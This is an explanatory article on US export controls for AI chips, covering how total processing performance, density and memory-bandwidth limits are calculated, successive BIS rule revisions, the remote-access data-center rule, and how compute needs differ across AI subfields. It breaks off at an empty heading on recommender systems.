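# Export controls on AI chips and the differing compute needs of AI subfields

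## Computing power in AI and the aims of chip controls

Export controls on AI chips are US rules that limit foreign sales of the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Exporters need a license to ship chips above the performance limits to a restricted country. Licenses are hardest to get for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS issued the first set of rules on 7 October 2022, targeting China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the license requirement to more countries, after public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The latest rule, issued in November 2026, covers data centers abroad that rent computing power to such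 companies.

Export controls on AI chips set numerical limits, mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second at its peak multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip's TPP is the same whether a company uses it to train chatbots, a laboratory uses it to model proteins or a manufacturer uses it to teach drones to recognize trucks. But these subfields of AI differ by orders of magnitude in the computing power they need, so a limit that heavily restricts work on language models may hardly affect drone vision. Whether a numerical limit can hold back the uses that worry governments therefore depends on how much computing power those uses need.

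### Training, inference and experiments

People in the field call computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the compute used by a finished job is its total FLOP. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that a country with plenty of compute is better able than others to train the most advanced models, deploy them at scale, and run the experiments that lead to better methods.

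Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A common approximation for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training handles many passages of text together, so a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it in many calculations, and the speed of training depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. But a chip that performed a thousand trillion FLOP every second without a pause would need more than eighteen years for this job, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange their corrections to the parameters at every step, and slow links between them leave expensive processors idle.

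Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. Here the bottleneck tends to shift to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters again. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes. A chip that reads 5,000 gigabytes per second from memory and performs a thousand trillion FLOP per second, round figures close to those of Nvidia's H200, would take 28 milliseconds per token to read the parameters and about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. For a single user, the chip therefore spends nearly all of its time waiting for memory. Serving many users at once narrows the gap, because each pass through memory then yields a token for every user, but memory bandwidth remains a common limit. Very large models are spread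 over several chips, so inference on them also requires good links between the chips.

Using a trained model to produce one answer, known as inference, takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it, but models produce a great many answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that most AI compute already went to inference. They cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. That estimate predates ChatGPT and covers only one company, so it is better evidence that inference takes the larger share than of how large that share is.

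Experiments are the least visible use of computing power. Before developers commit to a large training run, they test design changes on smaller models and discard most of them. Each test is a small training run, so arithmetic speed matters, but it may fit on a modest number of chips, and many tests can run at the same time without any connection between them. A laboratory can do this work on scattered or older hardware that would be poorly suited to one very large run. Published figures for training compute usually count only the final run, so they understate the computing power needed to develop the model.

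The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has begun to consider more than a chip's arithmetic speed. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters who want case-by-case review of a sale to China, instead of a presumption of denial, to report the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, which is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

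### Scaling laws

The case for controlling compute relies heavily on a pattern found in language models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss of each, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. As training compute grew over many orders of magnitude, loss fell smoothly, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that neither model size nor the amount of text limited training. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, so steady improvement requires repeatedly multiplying the compute used.

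Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. Before paying to train a larger model, a developer can use them to estimate how well it will predict text. They are also why a government might expect a rival with a tenth of the chips to produce a weaker model, if both use the same methods.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on more text, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model that had used about the same amount of compute. Better methods raise the performance developers can get from any amount of compute, so a given amount does not correspond to a fixed level of performance.

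Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show when a model becomes able to find a software flaw or help with a laboratory procedure. A curve for language is also a poor guide to subfields with other data and tasks, where the gains from extra compute may run out early because the data do. Sastry and colleagues call the amount of compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, other things being equal. But they note that some specialized systems have shown impressive abilities with far less compute than the leading general models. They also concede that their analysis is tilted toward finding compute important because it focuses on deep learning, the approach behind those leading models, which needs a lot of compute.

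### Why governments chose chips

AI development has two other technical inputs, data and algorithms, and governments have found both hard to contain. Anyone can copy a dataset, a method or a trained model at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one laboratory can use at a time.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute suits regulation. Outsiders can detect its large-scale use, because a big training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of power. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers by blocking delivery. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but have no comparable unit for an engineer's skill. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated in a few firms, so a rule that binds them can affect buyers almost everywhere. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and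 ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns.

All four properties hold best for large quantities of chips in large data centers, and some of them are weakening. Customers no longer need to possess a chip to use it, since they can rent time on hardware in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responds by requiring a license for chips bound for any data center, wherever it is located, that will supply significant volumes of compute to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Smuggling weakens exclusion more directly, and CNAS reports that it has already given China illegal access to advanced chips. Supply may also become less concentrated, because China is investing in its own chip production, including close to $100 billion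 through a state fund. Critics of the controls argue that they speed up this effort, while defenders reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022.

### What the controls are meant to achieve

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has stated its aims in each major rule, though the wording has varied. In 2023 it described the purpose as restricting "China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities", and mentioned weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also listed the military uses that concerned it for frontier models, the most capable models of the day: unmanned combat systems, battlefield awareness and decision-making, automatic target recognition, autopiloting, guidance for hypersonic weapons, and cyberattacks. These are different technical problems, and it is far from clear that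 all of them require a frontier model. Target recognition involves classifying images or radar returns, often on a processor aboard the weapon, while a model that plans a cyberattack has to read and write software.

The January 2026 rule, which opened the way for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions are meant partly to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This cap concerns the balance between two national industries and has no direct connection with any weapon, although the rule also bars military users.

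By November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had expanded its list of threats to include coordinated cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation" alongside weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. The bureau's interim final rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary. *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the rule does not change the technical parameters for controlled chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His phrase describes a commercial and strategic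 contest, which is broader than any of the weapons and attacks the bureau lists.

These statements involve three separate targets: a rival's whole AI industry, its armed forces, and particular dangerous capabilities. Officials have a reason to combine them, because China follows a policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security has cited Chinese state media that call integrated circuits the "main battlefield" of that policy. If any civilian data center may end up serving the armed forces, limiting the industry also limits them.

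A chip control can achieve one aim and fail at another. If the aim is to slow an industry, total compute is nearly all that matters, because an industry with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers, and a leak of a few thousand chips changes little. If the aim is to constrain armed forces, a shortage that hurts commercial developers may have no effect, because the military can draw on a small part of the country's supply and the government can give it chips first. If the aim is to block a specific capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the national total matters much less than whether any one group can assemble enough compute to reach it.

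### A threshold is a proxy

Regulators cannot easily observe the harm that someone might do with a chip, so they set a performance threshold and measure the chip's speed as a proxy. The proxy works only where the feared capability needs more compute than the threshold allows an actor to gather.

A limit on each chip's speed does not fix how much computing power an actor can gather. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second each, less than a third of the speed in the earlier examples, deliver about 10²⁴ FLOP if they run at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days. This is more than the 70-billion-parameter model required. Slower chips make the work more expensive because the developer must buy, power and connect more of them. The added cost may be prohibitive for a frontier model but may not be noticeable for a small one.

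The proxy can fail by catching harmless uses, a problem the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acknowledged in its exemptions. The November 2026 requirement for data centers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The 2023 rule also exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and stay below a set performance level, which spares most gaming hardware.

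Chip controls can also miss harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing compute, say one of the main limits of the approach is that some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little compute. They give specialized military AI as an example of a risk that probably calls for other tools. Exemptions can add to the problem, because consumer chips keep getting faster and a buyer might in time use exempt gaming hardware for the purposes the controls were meant to prevent.

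Lowering the compute threshold restricts more dangerous projects but also burdens more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. If a drone's target recognizer needs less compute than an online shop's recommender system, a limit based on compute alone cannot block the recognizer without also blocking the recommender, so regulators have to ask who the buyer is and what the chips are for.

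## How the rules measure a chip

To find out whether a processor needs an export license, a seller starts with its data sheet. Most cases depend on three numbers: how many operations the chip performs per second, how many bits each operation handles, and the area of silicon that does the processing, in square millimeters. Since January 2026, officials have also considered the speed of the chip's memory when reviewing applications to sell it to China. The license requirement also depends on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centers, which a data sheet cannot establish.

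### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced TPP in October 2023, after companies complained that they could calculate a chip's speed under the 2022 rule in several ways. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, the "Mac" in MacTOPS, is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that neural networks repeat most. MacTOPS is the number of these per second, in trillions, and the factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers already count both in the speeds they advertise, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. The exporter adds up the speeds of all the processing units on the chip, using the highest theoretical speed and whichever number format gives the highest score. Some chips run faster on sparse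 matrices because they can skip zeros, but the formula uses their ordinary speed.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives the same score (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so the score is the same whichever of the two formats the manufacturer quotes. But in 64-bit arithmetic the H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, which would give 4,288. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) mentions the modeling of nuclear explosions among its concerns. Because the formula keeps only the highest result, TPP does not show how well a chip would run such simulations.

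The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, covers logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading chips. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

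Both measures describe a chip under ideal conditions. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that a theoretical maximum assumes good cooling, data already inside the processor and no delay from memory. Training a large model comes closer to these conditions than inference does. The H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second and the H100 at 3,350. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the November 2026 limit on data centers, 12 million in aggregate TPP, into about 750 chips of either model.

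### Four revisions

Each revision changed what an exporter had to measure, and for the first two Nvidia designed chips that fell just outside the limits.

| Rule | Limit | Chip beneath the limit | What the next revision did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for chips with speed × bit length of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s | A800 and H800: arithmetic speed kept, links cut to 400 GB/s | Dropped the link condition and added density |
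| October 2023 | Upper tier: TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92. Lower tier: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | Controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which left the H20 untouched |
| December 2024 | License for high-bandwidth memory above 2 GB/s per square millimeter | No new design needed: the H20's memory was already packaged with its processor | Added a memory limit for whole chips, but only to decide how BIS reviews applications |
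| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 and AMD's MI325X, both already on sale | Left these limits unchanged in November 2026 |

The 2022 rule required a license only if a chip met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by failing either one. Nvidia kept its chips' processing performance and slowed the links between them. Its A100 had a score of 4,992 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s; the A800 was the same processor with 400 GB/s links. The H800 was likewise an H100 with its 900 GB/s links slowed. Slower links don't affect a job that fits on a single chip, and engineers can reduce the delay they cause in a large training run by rearranging the work. Within a year, BIS concluded that chips the 2022 rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

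The 2023 revision therefore made arithmetic speed sufficient by itself to put a chip in the upper tier. The A800 and H800, with TPP scores of 4,992 and 15,832, both fell into that tier. But a designer could have avoided a limit on speed alone by dividing an H100 into four small chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and selling them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density to block this workaround. Each quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the speed on a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the threshold of 5.92.

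The lower tier covers chips that BIS thought a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems. The rule created a license exception for these chips called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller shipping to China or another country in Group D:5 had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to clear the sale or refuse the exception. The exception was never available for military users. A seller of chips below both tiers needed neither a license nor a notification under this control list entry.

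### The H20

Nvidia built the H20 on the H100's die but reduced the chip's speed to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15 percent of the H100's rate. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

These two numbers put the H20 outside every branch of the rule. Its TPP was below the upper tier's limit of 4,800, and its density was below the alternative limit of 5.92. The first branch of the lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 was 32 points short. The H20 exceeded the second branch's TPP minimum of 1,600 but fell short of its density minimum of 3.2.

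This result depended on the large die. If Nvidia had reached the same speed on 740 square millimeters or less, the density would have been at least 3.2, putting the chip in the lower tier. At 400 square millimeters or less, it would have been in the upper tier. A company that wants to stay outside the rule must use far more silicon for each unit of computing speed, which raises costs for the seller and the buyer. Nvidia's two other data-center chips for China also fell outside both tiers. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit, while the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, below the 1,600 at which the tiers begin.

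The H20's lower arithmetic speed makes training much slower. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about 17 days on a thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak, and about 117 days on a thousand H20s. A developer could make up the difference with 6.7 times as many chips, along with the space, power and networking to run them.

For inference, the H20 can be faster than the standard H100. Nvidia gave it more memory (96 gigabytes versus 80) and more memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s versus 3,350). It also kept the H100's full link speed, since the 2023 rule no longer limited links. The 70-billion-parameter model needs two chips of either type, each holding half of its 140 gigabytes. For each token, an H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read its half of the parameters, and an H20 takes 17.5. The arithmetic adds less than half a millisecond on either chip.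 Leaving aside the time the two chips spend exchanging data, the H20 would answer a single user about 20 percent faster than the H100.

This advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once, because each user adds arithmetic. By the same rough calculation, the H20 falls behind the H100 once about 44 users share each read of the model from memory. Long conversations raise that number, since the chip must also read a separate record of each user's text. Reading a long prompt is mostly arithmetic, which favors the H100. The H20 was therefore good for writing long answers but poor for training, a difference that neither TPP nor performance density measures.

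### Memory enters the rules

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package, where short, dense connections let the processor read it very quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed export controls on these stacks because advanced AI models need their capacity and speed. The control applied only to memory sold separately, which is how a Chinese chipmaker would buy it to package with its own processor. The H20's memory was already packaged with a processor, so the H20 remained legal to sell even though its memory was faster than an H100's.

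The government closed that gap by letter. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Three months later Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses. The published limits on TPP and density stayed the same throughout.

The 2023 tiers still determine whether a chip needs a license. The January 2026 rule added two limits, one of them on memory bandwidth, that determine how the Bureau of Industry and Security judges license applications for China or Macau. The bureau reviews applications case by case for chips below both limits and presumes denial for the rest. To keep designers from hiding memory bandwidth, the rule counts every connection between the processor and its main memory, inside or outside the package, unless the exporter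 has already counted that connection as link speed, which the rule does not limit. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the product's specifications since its launch.

In 2026 BIS fitted its limits to existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed chips to fit under the 2022 and 2023 limits. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, which puts it within one percent of the TPP limit and eight percent of the bandwidth limit. The H200 has more room, at 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's next generation, the B200, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The H200 can now receive a license for China despite having 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, so the 2026 limits reflect a judgment about which generation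 of hardware to sell more than an estimate of what a dangerous project would need.

The rule also discourages special designs for China. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the cap on its exports rises and falls with its American shipments. For chips that need a license, Tom's Hardware is right that companies can no longer sell reduced versions to China alone. A new design below the 2023 tiers would not need a license under the chip entry, although a letter like the one Nvidia received could still require one.

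### Designed or marketed for data centers

The rules exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS added this exclusion in 2023 so that the new tiers would not cover more and more consumer products as ordinary chips became faster. Consumer chips at or above 4,800 fall under the entry, but their sellers could use the notification procedure instead of applying for a license.

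Nvidia's gaming cards show how much the limits on a chip depend on whether it is sold for data centers. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. For China, Nvidia disabled some of its processing cores and sold the result as the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The die measures 609 square millimeters, so the 4090D has a density of 7.7. That density would put a data center chip in the upper tier, but as a gaming card the 4090D needs no license under the chip entry. The L20 uses the same die design, but because Nvidia sells it for data centers, it had to stay at a TPP of about 1,900, roughly 40 percent of the 4090D's.

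A buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. These cards have less memory than data-center products and slower connections to one another, which makes them a poor choice for training a very large model. Those drawbacks matter much less for a model that fits on one card, so the exclusion is most useful for small models, including many that are not language models.

Server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, are sold for data centers, so the exclusion does not cover them, and designers have been adding circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that three CPUs by the company Tachyum, along with Tesla's D1, might need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to qualify for the notification procedure. BIS probably did not mean to include these CPUs, since its 2022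 list of intended targets named graphics processors and several other types but not general-purpose processors.

A CPU's score depends on its clock speed, and the rule does not specify whether to use the base speed or a higher speed that the cores can reach temporarily. CSET multiplies the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. For example, a processor might have 64 cores, each performing 2,048 eight-bit operations per cycle, on 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. At a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, which is below both tiers. If all the cores can temporarily run at 2.9 billion cycles per second, the TPP rises to about 3,040 and the density to 2.0, which puts the processor in the lower tier. CSET used the higher speed where manufacturers published one and asked BIS to set a standard.

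One reasonable argument against exempting CPUs is that cloud companies already use them for some inference, and Alibaba has advertised Intel's CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips. More CPUs would let Chinese companies reserve their scarcer AI chips for developing new models. There is also a reasonable argument for an exemption. China supplied 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023, and CSET expects designers to respond to the limits by disabling the matrix circuits and Chinese customers to turn to domestic suppliers. The restriction would then have cost American firms sales without stopping anyone from running ordinary software.

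The test is harder still for a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know how a customer will market them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added a note to the upper tier that requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in that tier and is meant for data centers, unless they have an accepted ground for treating it otherwise. One ground is based on the number of transistors, which is easier to check than a marketing plan but is still a fact about the hardware. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, this ground applies to a packaged chip without high-bandwidth memory if the chip has fewer than 35 billion transistors, for exports completed in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on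 where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Hardware and purpose

Some of these measurements indicate what kind of computation a chip suits. A high TPP helps with training, and high memory bandwidth helps a language model generate text, but neither shows which subfield the chip will be used in or for what purpose. A network that finds tumors in X-rays and one that finds tanks in aerial photographs may have the same architecture and perform the same multiplications. They differ in the images used to train them, which no measurement of the chip can show.

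The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in its 2022 rule, when discussing American support for Chinese chipmaking, that China's military-civil fusion policy makes it harder to tell which items will serve a forbidden use. This weakened existing controls, which mostly depended on the exporter knowing about such a use. A limit on the chip itself works without that knowledge, but it applies equally to every customer in China.

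The lowest limit in the chip rules shows that a threshold low enough to reach small systems can also cover consumer devices. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* describes a second entry, also from 2022, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange data with other chips at 150 GB/s or more. With 8-bit operations, the first figure corresponds to a TPP of just 64, which many phone processors exceed. BIS imposed this control for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea required a license but exports to China did not. In 2023, BIS made the chips eligible for an existing exception for consumer communication devices.

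The rules address a chip's intended use through separate conditions on the user. An exporter seeking case-by-case review for an H200 must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will screen customers who use the chips remotely, and list any such customers from China and seven other places. The laboratory that tests the shipment can verify the chips' TPP and memory bandwidth, but not the exporter's statements about use.

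## Limits on clusters, models and uses

Buyers can connect many chips, so since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also written limits on the size of a single machine, the computing power a customer may buy in a year, the training compute of a finished model, and the computing power a data center abroad may supply to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The data center limit took effect on 19 November 2026 and exempts one branch of AI by name, systems that recommend products and posts.

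### The supercomputer rule of 2022

The October 2022 rule covered whole machines as well as chips. Exporters needed a license for a processor they knew would go into a supercomputer in China, even if the processor fell below the chip limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed the rule at exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance.

Under the rule, a supercomputer is a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion FLOP per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 large server racks. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold and fit easily in that space. The H20 is very slow in 64-bit arithmetic, but it performs about 44 trillion FLOP per second at 32 bits, so roughly 4,500 of them also qualify as a supercomputer. The 2023 chip limits did not require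 a license to sell an H20, but a seller did need one if it knew the chip would be used in such a machine.

The definition suits the machines that national laboratories use for physical simulations, which need 64-bit numbers and processors close together. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and developers can spread it over several buildings if the links are fast enough. In principle, a developer could therefore avoid the definition by putting the same chips in a larger space. The rule also applied only to machines in the restricted countries, so it did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia.

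### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. It sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, Country Group D:5 and Macau remained cut off, and most other countries received a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

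Small orders did not count toward the quota. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), each customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The buyer had to certify that it met the conditions. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, BIS also wanted notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. The allowance limited only each year's purchases, so a customer could have accumulated three years' worth of chips.

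The rule also required a license to export the weights, or trained parameters, of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. The control would thus have loosened whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model.

One year's allowance of 1,700 H100s was far too small to produce a model that the weight control would cover. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would need almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The 50,000 chips in a national quota could do it in about two months if a country used them all for one project.

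BIS never enforced any of this. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General to decide whether that press release was itself a rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the framework. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), this eliminated the country tiers, the allowance for small orders, the weight control, and a provision that extended the weight control to certain models produced abroad. After that, the export rules had no limit stated in training compute.

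### Renting chips abroad

While the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centers there served customers in China. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice.

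The new rule requires a seller to get a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The seller must therefore find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

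The obligation continues after the sale. A data center that later starts to supply such companies above the limit needs its own authorization, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centers already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a license.

The limit is harder to avoid because separate sites count as one if their operators link them to share work as a single pool, and because the words "or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. So a Singaporean firm that rented 1,000 H100s to train a chatbot for a Chinese client would bring the data center under the rule.

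The rule controls exports, so the National Law Review concludes that it does not cover computing power rented inside the United States. A restricted company might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers abroad. It could not easily train one very large model on them, but it could run experiments or serve users. Lawyers also describe the count differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount supplied to "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which could mean adding up the access of many small tenants.

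A separate control applies even below 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. BIS now reads the phrase to include a data center that provides more than half of its computing power to such a company. Under that reading, exporting 300 H100s to a data center requires a license if a Chinese firm remotely uses most of the site's computing power, even though the site totals less than 5 million TPP.

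BIS maintains that the 2023 text always had this meaning. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". WilmerHale more broadly questions whether BIS has authority over remote access, since the agency had supported a bill to grant it that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. If a court finds that BIS lacked this authority, the agency could still control the sale of chips but might be unable to control how data centers use them afterwards.

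### What 12 million TPP can train

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a cluster of 758 exceeds 12 million. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives a peak of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Training runs reach only part of this peak. At 40 percent, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and completes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). That is four times what the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs, and about 2.3 percent of the Diffusion Rule's 10²⁶ FLOP.

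The result depends heavily on the number format and the length of the run. This table keeps the cluster at 12 million TPP and 40 percent of its peak:

| Number format | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

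The total grows almost fiftyfold from the top left to the bottom right, even though aggregate TPP is the same in every cell. The lower rows are somewhat optimistic because developers usually keep parts of the calculation at higher precision, and memory and links do not speed up as much as the arithmetic. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the last row requires newer chips.

Newer chips also change the 16-bit figure. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 because of its 4-bit speed, so 223 B300s exceed the limit. At 16 bits, they perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a third less than the 758 H100s. A customer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic therefore gets more computing power within the 12 million TPP limit by using the older chip.

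BIS says the rule denies access at a level "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence. A cluster at the limit would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits, so the limit is cautious if that is the standard for training. It makes more sense if BIS is also concerned about inference, experiments, or a company that rents from several places at once. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy in a year, and amounts to only 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had asked exporters to look closely at data centers above ten megawatts.

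The limit leaves plenty of room for small models, however. The cluster could finish a model that needs 10²¹ FLOP in under an hour. One eight-chip server, with about a hundredth of the permitted computing power, would take less than four days. A project of that size can stay below the limit whatever its purpose.

### The exemption for recommender systems

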